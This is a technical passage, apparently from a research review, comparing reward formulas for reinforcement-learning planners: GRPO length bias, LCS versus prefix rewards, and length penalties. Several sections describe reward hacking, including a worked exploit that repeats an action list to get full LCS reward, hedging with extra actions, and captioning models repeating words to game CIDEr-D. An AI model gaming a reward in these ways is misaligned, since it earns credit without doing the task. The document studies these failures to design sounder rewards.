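Responses may grow longer because of GRPO rather than the reward, since GRPO's division by response length weakens the penalty on long, low-scoring responses. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and colleagues tested this by changing the optimiser and keeping the reward fixed. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. One run used GRPO, and the other used Dr. GRPO, which drops the divisions by length and by the standard deviation.

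Responses grew in both runs while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, but under Dr. GRPO they did not. The model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers on test problems. Both runs used the same reward, so the difference must come from the optimiser. Switching to PPO, GRPO's predecessor, may not remove the effect, because all five open-source PPO implementations that Liu and colleagues examined also divide by length.

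Because Dr. GRPO makes two changes, this comparison doesn't show which of them matters. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) isolates the division by the standard deviation, using Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Responses grew faster and stayed longer with that division than without it. The researchers then trained one model only on responses with positive advantages and another only on those with negative advantages. Only the run with negative advantages reproduced the rapid growth. The reward rose at the same pace in every run for the first 25 steps, so the early reward curve didn't reveal the difference. Later the reward stalled in the run that used the division.

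Equally good evidence shows that the reward can decide whether outputs grow or shrink. Rahman and colleagues used GRPO with the division by length throughout, yet one reward led to ever more steps and another to a single step. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar contrast in models that answer questions about audio. Response length fell nearly to zero under a standard GRPO set-up. When the researchers added a rubric-based reward for reasoning steps, length grew without limit unless they also penalised it.

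Responses can also grow longer after a designer stops dividing by response length. In *Cliff*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) weighted every token in a group equally. Their method uses a stronger model to find the first mistake in a failed solution and can give positive credit to everything before it. They set this credit to zero because doing so avoided what they call length hacking.

*What Broke & Why* recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer and accuracy doesn't improve. That is sensible when the reward is for a correct final answer, but these results complicate the advice for overlap rewards. With an overlap reward, padding produces the same pattern, and changing the optimiser would not remove the reward that causes it.

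Three short training runs can separate the explanations. They should use the same starting model, prompts and random seeds.

| Run | If the reward causes the growth | If the optimiser causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall reward, GRPO | Grows | Grows |
| Recall reward, Dr. GRPO | Still grows | Growth stops or slows |
| Recall over only the first N actions, GRPO | Growth stops or slows | Still grows |

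N is the number of actions in the reference. In the third run, actions after the Nth earn nothing, so the reward no longer favours lists longer than the reference. If both changes reduce the growth, both causes probably contribute to it.

The controls are imperfect. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes Dr. GRPO and DAPO, another variant that changes how the loss weights tokens, as only partial remedies for length bias, so some growth in response length under Dr. GRPO does not prove that the reward is at fault. A run with random rewards would not help much as a control either. Rahman and colleagues used coin flips as rewards to check that their gains in accuracy were real, and accuracy stayed at its starting value. But random rewards give long responses positive advantages as often as negative ones, so the effects of dividing by length mostly cancel out.

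Comparing the lengths of the reasoning text and the action list gives some evidence of what is causing the padding, without extra runs. The optimiser's bias affects every token in a response, whereas an overlap reward counts only actions, so if the reasoning text grows while the action list stays the same length, the overlap reward is not directly responsible.

Comparing the lengths of high-scoring and low-scoring responses to the same prompt also helps. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tracks this gap during training and finds that, when a 1.7-billion-parameter model trains with GRPO's division by length, its incorrect responses tend to be longer than its correct ones. Under a recall reward, padding should produce the opposite pattern, with longer action lists scoring higher. A planner that is learning to include missing steps would produce the same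 pattern, so the success rate is still needed to distinguish the two.

The timing of the growth is a weaker clue. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, dividing by length favours longer responses when accuracy is low and shorter ones when it is high, so growth caused by this division should fade as a planner improves. But *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) notes that earlier studies often saw reasoning get longer and then shorter during reinforcement learning, so the cause can't be determined from a curve with that shape.

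## How to score the order of actions

Recall gives full marks to a plan that contains every reference action in a useless order. Planner teams have tried several ways to make order count. If the reference has N actions, the main ones are:

- Position-by-position matching counts the places where the output and the reference have the same action, and divides by N.
- A prefix reward counts the p actions that are right before the first mistake. The simplest version is p/N. Another is p(p + 1)/(N(N + 1)), which gives later actions more weight.
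- An LCS reward is L/N, where L is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest list of actions found in both plans in the same order, gaps allowed.

The table scores several plans against the reference "find an apple, pick up the apple, find a table, put down the apple".

| Plan | Position | Prefix, p/N | Prefix, p(p + 1)/(N(N + 1)) | LCS | Reaches the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
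| The reference itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Reordered: find a table, put down the apple, find an apple, pick up the apple | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| Early error: "find a fridge" replaces "find an apple" | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | No |
| Early detour: "find a fridge", then the whole reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Useless tail: the whole reference, then find, open and close the fridge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

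The last column assumes that the robot starts away from the apple and stops as soon as the goal is met, as it does in EmbodiedBench.

Recall would give the reordered plan a 1, so every ordered reward is an improvement there. The early error and the early detour are harder to score. A detour shifts every later action by one position, so position-by-position matching gives no credit to a plan that works. LCS scores the detour well but gives 0.75 to the plan with the early error, in which the robot never gets hold of the apple. A prefix reward correctly gives the plan with the error 0, but it also gives 0 to the plan with the detour, which works.

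The prefix reward also depends on when the mistake happens. If the robot finds a fridge instead of a table in the third step, the score is 0.5 with p/N and 0.3 with the weighted version. Position-by-position matching and LCS give 0.75, the same as for the early error.

None of these rewards lowers the score of the plan with the useless tail.

### The LCS reward in RoboGPT-R1

A program finds L by filling in a table. Let L(i, j) be the LCS length for the first i actions of the output and the first j of the reference, with L(i, 0) = L(0, j) = 0. If output action i is the same as reference action j, then L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1. Otherwise, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1). For a 20-action output and a 10-action reference, the program computes only 200 entries, which takes almost no time compared with running a simulator.

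RoboGPT-R1 uses this as its accuracy reward. Liu and colleagues write it as k/n, where k is the LCS length and n is the length of the reference, so the total reward is

R = 0.2 · R_format + 0.8 · k/n

They chose LCS over a prefix reward because a planner can make a mistake early on, recover and still complete the task. To test the choice, they took a three-billion-parameter model that had finished supervised fine-tuning and trained it with three different accuracy rewards. They kept the starting model, data, number of updates and format reward the same. These are the success rates that Liu and colleagues report on EB-ALFRED:

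| Accuracy reward | All 300 tasks | 50 long-horizon tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 42.00% | 26% |
| Step accuracy | 43.67% | 20% |
| Earlier prefix-style reward | 48.33% | 34% |
| LCS | 55.33% | 50% |

The LCS planner solved 21 more tasks than the prefix planner. Eight of these were long-horizon tasks and six were spatial, while the two planners solved the same number of basic tasks. The fall from 26% to 20% under step accuracy amounts to only three tasks, so it could easily be due to chance.

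Prefix rewards give less information about long plans, which may explain why LCS did better there. Suppose a planner has an 80% chance of getting each action right, independently of the others. The weighted prefix reward then averages 0.53 for a four-action plan but only 0.14 for a 15-action plan, while LCS averages at least 0.80 for both. Under GRPO, the problem is ties rather than the low average itself. If two 15-action plans both go wrong at the second action, they get the same prefix reward, even if one gets all 13 remaining actions right and the other gets none right. The training prompts that start partway through a recording reduce this problem somewhat.

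This LCS reward is the accuracy reward that rose from 0.30 to 0.80 during training. The format reward started at about 0.95 and levelled off near 1 within roughly 20 of the 80 steps, so nearly all of the later learning signal came from LCS. The reinforcement-learning data came mostly from the original ALFRED recordings, whose actions differ from those in EB-ALFRED, so part of the rise may have come from the planner learning which actions the recordings use instead of planning better. But the success rate rose too, so the planner did improve.

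RoboGPT-R1 succeeded on 22% of tasks in the unseen EB-Habitat suite, compared with 14.67% for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues compared the three rewards only on EB-ALFRED, so there is no evidence of how much LCS contributed to the EB-Habitat result.

### The ablation does not test the claim about longer plans

Liu and colleagues claim that extra actions raise a simple overlap reward. Testing this would require a run with a reward that counts matches in any order, such as recall, which their comparison doesn't include. They describe step accuracy as the ratio of strictly matched actions, step by step, which most likely means position-by-position matching. This gives the reordered apple plan a score of 0, so their complaint that step-wise metrics accept the right actions in the wrong order doesn't apply to step accuracy.

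They don't say what they divide by to get step accuracy. If they divide by the length of the reference, actions after its end add nothing to the score. If they divide by the length of the output, those actions lower it.

The paper also does not report how long the plans were under any of the rewards, in the main text or the appendices, so we cannot tell whether the planner trained on step accuracy wrote longer plans than the others.

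The result fits poorly with the claim. LCS produced the highest success rate even though it is the easiest of the three rewards to raise with extra actions, since an action inserted anywhere in the plan can add a match. Padding may have been rare in these runs, or some of the extra actions may have been steps the planner had been leaving out. The ablation is good evidence that LCS trained this model better than the other two rewards did, but it provides no evidence about length.

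### LCS has no term for output length

Output length doesn't appear in k/n. Inserting an action can't shorten the LCS, because the actions that matched before stay in the same order. The break-even probability for an extra action is therefore 0, as it is for recall.

As an extreme example, suppose there are six possible actions, and the planner lists all of them in this order: put down the apple, find a table, pick up the apple, find an apple, find a fridge, open the fridge. It then repeats the list three more times, making 24 actions. This output contains every possible four-action plan in the right order, because the first action can come from the first copy, the second from the second copy, and so on. The LCS with the apple reference is 4, so k/n is 1. Every action is on the allowed list and well-formed, so the format reward is also 1, and the total reward is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. But the robot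 always goes to the table just before it tries to pick up the apple, so it never picks up the apple unless the apple is already at the table.

Repeating the list fewer times gives nearly the same reward. The next table shows the LCS reward for repeating a list of six actions when the reference is four different actions from that list, in random order.

| Copies of the list | Actions written | Average LCS reward | Chance of full reward |
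|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.60 | 4% |
| 2 | 12 | 0.86 | 50% |
| 3 | 18 | 0.99 | 96% |
| 4 | 24 | 1.00 | 100% |

Recall gives full reward for one copy of the list, whereas LCS requires more copies, so LCS does make this exploit harder. Position-by-position matching limits it much more, giving the list an average reward of 0.17 no matter how many times the planner repeats it. Prefix rewards give even less.

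A planner couldn't do this with every action in an EB-ALFRED scene, because even one copy of that list exceeds RoboGPT-R1's response limit. But 24 actions take only about 480 tokens, so the exploit fits within the limit once the planner has narrowed the choice to a few plausible actions.

A planner is more likely to pad its plan by hedging with one extra action. Suppose it can't tell whether the apple belongs on the table or the countertop, and writes "find an apple, pick up the apple, find a table, find a countertop, put down the apple". This plan contains the whole reference in order, so LCS gives it a 1, but the apple ends up on the countertop instead of the table. Position-by-position matching gives it 0.75, and the weighted prefix reward gives it 0.6. Under LCS, GRPO would reinforce this plan as strongly as a correct one.

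The format reward doesn't prevent this and can add to the incentive. If one of four actions has a name that doesn't match its number, the share of matching names is 0.75. Adding four more actions with matching names raises the share to 0.875, which adds 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.01 to the total reward.

Liu and colleagues describe a planner that had to place two rolls of toilet paper. It put the first on the back of the toilet, then kept repeating "find" and "pick up" without placing the second. The researchers think the roll it had already placed distracted the model, and report that such failures are more common when a task involves identical objects. The LCS reward does not discourage such loops, but nothing suggests that it caused this one.

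### ORBIT and the prefix reward

The prefix-style reward in the RoboGPT-R1 comparison comes from the 2025 paper *Reinforced Reasoning for Embodied Planning*. The same team kept its formula for a newer method called ORBIT, which Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Offline Reward for Multi-Step Embodied Planning*, trained on a seven-billion-parameter model. They write the reward as

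n(n + 1)/(k(k + 1))

Here n is the number of correct actions before the first mistake and k is the length of the reference. The letters have different meanings in RoboGPT-R1's k/n. Each of these actions adds to the score in proportion to its position in the plan, so in a four-action plan the first adds 0.1, the second 0.2, the third 0.3 and the last 0.4.

ORBIT reached 72.4% on EB-ALFRED, up from 57.3% after supervised fine-tuning alone. Continued supervised training on the recordings used for reinforcement learning gave 66.8%, so the gain didn't come only from seeing more data. Five runs with different random seeds ranged from 71.8% to 73.6%. If RoboGPT-R1's runs vary as little, the seven-point gap between its LCS and prefix planners is too large to come from the seed.

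Wu and colleagues also tried the simpler n/k and two rewards based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. One measured the cosine similarity between the planner's actions and the expert's. The other used optimal transport, which measures the least total movement needed to turn one set of embeddings into the other. The weighted prefix reward did better than all three, though they show this only in a chart. They suggest exact matching avoids giving credit for similarities that don't matter. That is plausible for household actions, since "find a table" and "find a countertop" have similar meanings but send the robot to different places.

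Partial credit may matter less in ORBIT than its formula suggests. The method samples eight responses per prompt and discards the group if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of them earn the full reward. A group with no perfect plan therefore never reaches the optimiser, even though partial credit would be most useful there. In the remaining groups, partial credit only helps to rank the imperfect plans. The filter may also remove many prompts that ask for long plans, because perfect responses to them are rare.

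#### Imperfect references

The team tested how much ORBIT depends on good expert plans by adding irrelevant actions and unnecessary trips to some of them.

| Expert data for reinforcement learning | Success rate on EB-ALFRED |
|---|---|
| All of it, unchanged | 72.4% |
| All of it, 10% perturbed | 69.6% |
| All of it, 20% perturbed | 64.0% |
| A random half, unchanged | 68.4% |
| A random fifth, unchanged | 65.2% |

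Perturbing a fifth of ORBIT's expert plans reduced performance about as much as discarding four fifths of them. Wu and colleagues conclude that ORBIT is robust to imperfect plans, but this comparison suggests that a designer who can identify bad reference plans should delete them.

Prefix rewards are especially sensitive to this kind of error. If someone adds "find a fridge" to the start of the apple reference, the correct four-action plan scores 0 with a prefix reward but 4/5 with LCS. LCS might therefore be more robust to these perturbations, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

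#### Cost compared with online training

ORBIT never runs a plan during training. Each update takes about 2 minutes, compared with 12 to 15 minutes for online reinforcement learning, where the planner acts in a simulator. The whole reinforcement-learning stage takes 8 to 10 hours instead of 36 to 40. ORBIT also did better than ERA, the best online method in the comparison, which reached 67.2% with a seven-billion-parameter model.

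Wu and colleagues also object that success is a sparse reward, but online training can use denser ones. *ERA* (2025) rewards the planner for reaching subgoals as well as for success, and its three-billion-parameter model averaged 65.2%. Cost is therefore a stronger argument than sparsity for ORBIT's offline reward.

### What ORBIT's bound guarantees

Wu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using the prefix reward in place of true success. They prove an upper limit on how much two ideal planners, one trained on each reward, can differ.

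Both start from the same model with the same drift penalty β, so the exp(reward/β) formula for the optimal policy applies to each. Suppose the two rewards never differ by more than δ for any plan. The exponents then differ by at most δ/β, and rescaling adds at most another δ/β. This gives

KL divergence ≤ 2δ/β and total variation ≤ √(δ/β)

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the probabilities the two planners give to the same plan. Total variation, which is easier to interpret, is the largest difference between the probabilities the two planners give to the same set of plans. It always lies between 0 and 1, so an upper limit above 1 gives no information.

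For the prefix reward, Wu and colleagues show that δ is at most the larger of

1 − n_min(n_min + 1)/(k(k + 1)) and (k − 1)/(k + 1)

where n_min is the smallest number of opening actions that any successful plan shares with the expert's. The first expression covers successful plans that differ from the expert's, and the second covers a failed plan that goes wrong only at the last action.

If a reference has ten actions and, in the most favourable case, only the expert's plan succeeds, the first expression is 0 and the second is 9/11, or 0.82. With RoboGPT-R1's β of 0.01, the KL divergence is at most 164 and the total variation at most 9. The limit on total variation is useless, because total variation can't exceed 1.

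If a valid plan starts differently from the expert's, n_min is 0, δ is 1, and the limits rise to 200 and 10. Almost every task has such a plan. According to the prompts, going to an object or location is always valid if it exists in the scene, so a planner can put a harmless detour in front of almost any successful plan.

When δ is 1, the bound is no tighter than for any other pair of rewards between 0 and 1, so a reward that gave 1 to every failed plan and 0 to every successful one would have the same guarantee.

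The bound on total variation is informative only when β is larger than δ, which in the favourable ten-action case means a β above 0.82. With a penalty that strong, training could raise the odds of a perfect plan over a worthless one by a factor of at most exp(1/0.82), or about 3.4, so both planners would stay close to the starting model regardless of the reward. ORBIT's published settings use a KL coefficient of 0, which makes the bound infinite.

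The bound also relies on the assumption, used in the second expression, that a plan succeeds if it begins with the whole reference. This holds in EmbodiedBench, where the episode ends once the robot reaches the goal. But a robot that carries out its entire plan could put the apple on the table and then pick it up again. That plan would have a prefix reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, so δ would be 1 even if the expert's plan were the only good one.

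Wu and colleagues say that the bound keeps the planner "provably close" to one trained on true success. The mathematics is correct, but at realistic values of β the bound doesn't support that description, so the evidence for ORBIT is its success rate.

### Why 72.4% and 55.33% do not settle the question

ORBIT's 72.4% with a prefix reward is well above RoboGPT-R1's 55.33% with LCS, but the two scores cover different tasks because ORBIT's average leaves out the long-horizon subset. Wu and colleagues describe that subset as still challenging for their method, and it is where LCS had its largest advantage over the prefix reward.

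The following averages use only the five subsets that both papers report.

| Planner | Parameters | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGPT-R1 with the prefix-style reward | 3 billion | 45.2% | 51.2% | 6.0 points |
| RoboGPT-R1 with LCS | 3 billion | 45.2% | 56.4% | 11.2 points |
| ORBIT with the prefix reward | 7 billion | 57.3% | 72.4% | 15.1 points |

ORBIT was ahead before reinforcement learning began. Its model is more than twice as large as RoboGPT-R1's, and its supervised training used 8,839 examples, compared with just over 5,000 for RoboGPT-R1. The reinforcement learning data also makes a large difference. RoboGPT-R1 reached 55.33% with its larger dataset and 44.33% with its smaller one. That 11-point gap is larger than the 7-point gap between LCS and the prefix reward.

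The team's earlier planner is the clearest reason not to compare rewards across papers. In 2025, Wu and colleagues used the same prefix formula, seven-billion-parameter base model and number of ALFRED prompts as ORBIT, and reached 41.6% on these five subsets. ORBIT scored about 31 points higher with essentially the same accuracy reward.

ORBIT's experiments don't include LCS, so the RoboGPT-R1 ablation is the only direct comparison of the two. It favours LCS for a small model on one benchmark. A better test would train ORBIT's model once with each reward, include the long-horizon tasks and record the length of every plan.

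### Earning nothing for an extra step is not a penalty

A reward can stop paying for extra steps without making them cost anything. The difference is easy to miss, as a planner for software tools shows. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, trained a language model to break a question into steps and choose a tool for each one. If the reference has m steps, each step of the plan earns

- 1/m if it is among the first m steps and uses the same tool as the reference at that position
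- 0 otherwise

The total is a position-by-position reward with a maximum of 1. Wang and colleagues write that it "naturally penalizes" plans that are too long, because steps beyond m earn nothing. But a plan with four correct steps followed by ten extra ones still gets 1, the same as the correct plan alone. Only plans that are too short lose reward for their length.

This favours long plans, because the planner isn't given the number of steps in the reference. Suppose it has written four correct steps, and there is a 30% chance that the reference contains a fifth. If its best guess for that step has a 50% chance of being right, adding it raises the expected reward by 0.3 × 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.03. If the reference has only four steps, the extra step doesn't lower the reward. Under ORBIT's weighted prefix reward, the fifth action is worth 1/3, so the expected gain is 0.05. The planner therefore maximises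 its expected reward by adding steps as long as there is any chance that the reference continues.

Whether useless steps at the end of a plan do harm depends on how the plan is used. In EmbodiedBench, the robot never reaches the extra steps at the end of a correct plan. In PEARL, a second model carries out every step and returns the result of the last one as its answer. An extra step can therefore replace a correct answer with a wrong one, even though the plan gets a perfect reward.

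We can't tell whether this happened with PEARL, because Wang and colleagues don't report how long its plans were. Their results do show that a dense reward can help. PEARL answered 56.5% of the questions correctly on ToolHop, a benchmark whose tasks take about four steps on average, but 23.4% when the team removed the planning reward and trained only on whether the final answer was right.

The reward for the 2025 planner from Wu and colleagues penalized extra actions only when the reference had one action. If the planner wrote more than one, it lost 0.25, so a correct action followed by a useless one earned 0.75 instead of 1. For longer references, there was no penalty for useless actions at the end, however many there were. Models also add such actions without any reward to encourage them. In one example from the ORBIT paper, the untrained model has to put books on a desk. It plans to fetch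 one, put it on the desk, and then find a safe and close it.

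## How to correct for length

Scoring the order of actions does not penalize useless steps at the end of a plan. To penalize them, a designer has to include output length in the formula. From mildest to strictest, the reward can divide the matches by the length of the longer plan, multiply the score by a factor that shrinks as excess length grows, subtract a penalty for each step, or cap the output. This order is approximate, because a steep factor can be harsher than a small penalty.

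As before, M is the number of actions in the output, N is the number in the reference, and c is the number that match.

### Dividing by the longer plan

The mildest correction is c/max(M, N), which is the lower of precision and recall. While the plan is shorter than the reference, the divisor stays at N, so extra actions don't lower the score, just as under recall. Once the plan is as long as the reference, every extra action increases the divisor, and adding one raises the expected score only if its probability of matching exceeds the current precision. For a four-action plan with two matches against a four-action reference, this break-even probability is 0.5, twice that of F1.

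*Reinforced Embodied Planning with Verifiable Reward for Real-World Robotic Manipulation* (Bo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds on this formula in REVER, a method for training a robot arm's planner. Steps such as "put the cup on the table" can get partial credit, with 0.3 for a matching verb and 0.7 for matching objects. A program pairs output steps one-to-one with reference steps to maximize their total similarity (a maximum-weight bipartite matching), then divides that total by max(M, N).

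The abstract describes this matching as ordered, but the formula allows any output step to pair with any reference step, and the method section presents tolerance of reordering as a strength. The reordered apple plan would therefore score 1. To check order as well, a designer could instead divide the LCS length by max(M, N).

This correction has no coefficient to tune, and the score stays between 0 and 1. It also avoids the step-splitting exploit in *ScalePRM*, where any step that a judge found correct raised the score. With this correction, an extra step can raise the score only if it matches a reference step that no other step has matched.

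### Multiplying by a factor that shrinks

In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to watch a video and name a person's emotions in any words it likes. The reward was an F1 score that grouped synonyms before counting. If the reference is "happy, surprised", the answers "happy" and "happy, joyful, cheerful" both get a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Adding synonyms didn't lower the reward, and another word might match the reference, so the model learned to write long lists of emotion words.

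Grouping weakens F1's usual protection against guessing. At an F1 of 0.6, a word that is certain to start a new group is worth adding only if it has at least a 30% chance of matching. If the word has a 60% chance of falling into a group already on the list, where it does no harm, a 12% chance of a new match is enough. The reward also averages over five ways of grouping emotions, so a word can be a harmless synonym under one and a new match under another.

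Lian and colleagues tried multiplying the reward by each of three factors. All equal 1 until the list is longer than the reference. The scores below are F1 percentages on a test of open-vocabulary emotion recognition.

| Factor when M > N | Value for eight words against four | Score, single run | Score, mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(M − N + 1) | 0.20 | 67.60 | 67.74 |
| N/M | 0.50 | 67.79 | 68.05 |
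| log N/log M | 0.67 | 68.05 | 68.00 |
| None | 1 | 68.39 | Not reported |

All three factors stopped the overlong lists. The team prefers N/M and the logarithmic factor because the reward degraded under the strictest one. Those two scored about the same, with three-run means that differ by 0.05, while the N/M runs have a standard deviation of 0.33. An earlier version of the work, *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reports 67.44 for the strictest factor and 62.52 for a model without reinforcement learning. The factors therefore removed little of the gain from reinforcement learning. But the test can't show any benefit from shorter lists, because it ignores synonyms just as the reward does.

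The logarithmic factor penalizes extra items too heavily when the reference has only one item. Log N is then 0, so a single extra item removes the whole reward, whereas the other two factors only halve it. One-item references are common in planner training data like that of Wu and colleagues, where the last prompt cut from each recording has only one action left.

The main argument for multiplying the reward by a length factor is that a worthless answer scores 0 however short it is. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) argues that subtracting a length penalty instead gives the model a second objective, which it can optimize without doing the task. In the paper's experiments, subtraction quickly shortened answers and severely reduced performance whatever the weight of the penalty, while multiplication avoided this collapse.

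### Subtracting a penalty per step

REVER also subtracts 0.1 for every step by which the plan's length differs from the reference. When steps match completely or not at all, the content score is

c/max(M, N) − 0.1 · |M − N|

A four-action plan with two matches against a four-action reference scores 0.5. If the planner adds a fifth action that is certain to match, the score is 3/5 − 0.1, which is still 0.5, so adding any less certain action lowers the expected score. Once a plan has nine or more actions and is at least as long as the reference, no extra action can raise its score.

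Subtracting a penalty for each step lets a designer directly set the penalty above the value of a likely match. But a fixed penalty suits only some plan lengths. One match is worth 0.25 against a four-action reference and 0.05 against a 20-action one, so a penalty of 0.1 per step cancels less than half a match in the first case and two matches in the second.

GRPO can also turn the penalty into a reward for wrong plans. If four plans match nothing in a four-action reference and have four, five, six and seven actions, they score 0, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. The four-action plan then gets an advantage of +1.34 for having the right length. If the length factor were multiplied instead, all four would score 0 and have no effect on training.

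One very long plan can also distort the advantages of its whole group. If three plans score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and a fourth contains the full four-action reference plus 16 useless actions, the fourth scores 4/20 − 1.6 = −1.4. The other three then get advantages of 0.46, 0.58 and 0.69, so training hardly distinguishes between them. Limiting the penalty to 0.4 would spread these advantages to 0.28, 0.57 and 0.85. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) limits its penalty to 0.25 or 0.40, depending on the dataset.

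Bo and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with the REVER reward. The model scored 76% at writing complete plans for tasks from the team's own dataset, against 24% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 26% for RoboBrain2-32B, a larger model built for robots. But the test used the same kind of matching as the training reward and required fixed wording for each step. Claude Sonnet 4 scored close to zero because it didn't keep to that wording. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the REVER model scored 59.3%, behind Gemini's 66.9% and Claude's 64.1%.

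The team's trials on a real robot arm are better evidence that the planner works. In ten attempts at each of ten instructions, the full system completed 76% of tasks, while the same low-level controller without a planner completed 11%. But Bo and colleagues didn't train a version without the length penalty, so the trials don't show whether the penalty helped, and the argument for it depends on the formula alone.

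### Capping the output

A cap can be a hard limit, as in the simple version that *DLER* (2025) describes, where any response over a fixed length gets a reward of 0. This needs no reference plan, and lucky matches can't make up for going over the limit. In EmbodiedBench, the 30 steps that the environment allows would be a natural limit.

A cap of 30 actions has no effect on plans within the limit, so a planner could still add 26 useless actions to a four-action plan. It also penalizes slightly longer plans too heavily, because a correct plan with 31 actions scores the same as nonsense. If every sampled plan exceeds the limit, they all get the same score and provide no training signal for GRPO.

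A gentler cap counts matches only among the first N actions. As in PEARL, extra actions then earn nothing but also cost nothing.

The next table compares the corrections in two situations. The middle column gives the break-even probability for adding a fifth action to a four-action plan that has two matches with a four-action reference. The last column gives the score of a plan of two correct actions before and after the planner adds a useless third.

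| Reward | Break-even for a fifth action | Effect of a useless third action |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.25 | 0.67 → 0.57 |
| c/max(M, N) | 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| F1 × log N/log M | 0.61 | 0.67 → 0.57 |
| F1 × N/M | 0.81 | 0.67 → 0.57 |
| REVER | 1 | 0.30 → 0.40 |
| F1 × 1/(M − N + 1) | Never pays | 0.67 → 0.57 |
| Recall over the first N actions | Never pays | 0.50 → 0.50 |

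### How a length target can cause padding

REVER is the only reward in the table that goes up when the plan includes the useless action. The two-action plan scores 2/4 − 0.2 = 0.3. A useless third action brings the plan closer to the reference length and raises the score to 0.4, and a useless fourth raises it to 0.5. A correct third action would raise the score to 0.65, but a planner that can't predict the next correct action still scores higher by adding any action than by stopping.

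The planner has to choose a plan length M without access to the reference length N. The average of |M − N| is smallest when M is the median length of the possible references, so the penalty trains the planner to write plans of typical length even when it has no more useful steps to add. Subtracting 0.1 only for steps beyond the reference length would remove this incentive.

Researchers who work on image captions met the same problem earlier. *CIDEr* (2014) introduced a metric that compares a caption with human captions by the words and short phrases they share, giving more weight to rarer ones. Its creators expected programs to game it, since repeating high-confidence words in a long sentence could raise the score. They therefore proposed a variant, CIDEr-D, which multiplies the similarity by

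exp(−(M − N)²/(2σ²))

where M and N now count words and σ is 6. This Gaussian factor is 1 when the lengths are equal and falls off on both sides. They also saw that a program could repeat words until it reached the right length, so they clipped the counts: a phrase earns credit no more often than it occurs in the reference.

That defence failed on longer captions. In *CIDEr-R*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2021) trained captioning models with reinforcement learning on two datasets. Captions in MS COCO, the standard English dataset, average 10.5 words and vary little in length. The Portuguese image descriptions, taken from Instagram, average 37.8 words with a standard deviation of 26.8, and each image has only one reference. With CIDEr-D as the reward, the model trained on the Portuguese data repeated words to reach the reference length. For a photograph of a bridge's toll plaza, it used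 the word for "aerial" three times in a row and the word for "houses" six times.

This happens because the formula gives a 20-word caption a length factor of 0.011 against a 38-word reference. Padding the caption to 38 words with repeated words raises the factor to 1, a 90-fold gain. Clipping stops the repeated words from earning new matches, and repetition lowers the similarity somewhat, but neither effect comes close to offsetting that gain.

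dos Santos and colleagues replaced 2σ² with N², so that the tolerance grows with the reference. The 20-word caption then gets a factor of 0.80. They added a separate penalty for repeated words and gave it four times the weight of the length factor. Their models wrote shorter captions with less repetition, as the printed examples show. The scores are less conclusive. On the long Portuguese captions, each model did better on the metric it had trained on. On a subset with at most 20 words per reference, though, training on the new metric improved even the CIDEr-D score, from 9.5 to 10.9.

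### What length penalties can cost

A length penalty can also remove useful output. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model that answers questions about long documents. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria the answer met. These are the results on CL-bench, a test of the same skill, with median lengths in tokens.

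| Training | Accuracy | Reasoning length | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 22.80% | 7,626 | 1,492 |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 24.60% | 10,481 | 2,569 |
| Plus reinforcement learning with a length penalty | 20.91% | 4,012 | 1,754 |

Reinforcement learning made the responses longer, and the model failed the criteria against invented content about 2% more often. The researchers suspected reward hacking and added a penalty on reasoning length that started at 8,000 tokens and grew until the reward reached 0 at 16,000. Accuracy then fell below what it had been before reinforcement learning, and the median reasoning length dropped to about half the 8,000-token threshold. The penalty probably removed at least some necessary reasoning.

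More reasoning didn't always help, though. When half of the reward depended on meeting every criterion, reasoning grew to 14,398 tokens, but accuracy was only 22.8%. So length alone is a poor guide to whether a penalty is needed.

For a planner, it makes sense to penalise the number of actions and not the length of the reasoning text, because an overlap reward gives credit for actions. A penalty on total tokens could cut the reasoning needed to find the right actions, while barely affecting a padded action list of a few hundred tokens.

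Under GRPO, a length penalty can also make correct answers less likely. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with six responses, three correct and three wrong. Without a length penalty, each correct response has an advantage of +1. A penalty on the correct responses lowers their rewards to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, while the wrong ones stay at 0. The longest correct response is now below the group average and has an advantage of −0.17, so training discourages it. Multiplying the reward by a length factor doesn't prevent this. For an output of eight items, with M = 8 and N = 4, the factor 1/(M − N + 1) reduces a reward of 1 to the same 0.2.

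*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports that length penalties under GRPO often lead to a sudden, severe drop in both response length and accuracy. A designer who adds a penalty should therefore check whether plans have become too short as well as whether padding has stopped.

### Too short is usually worse than too long

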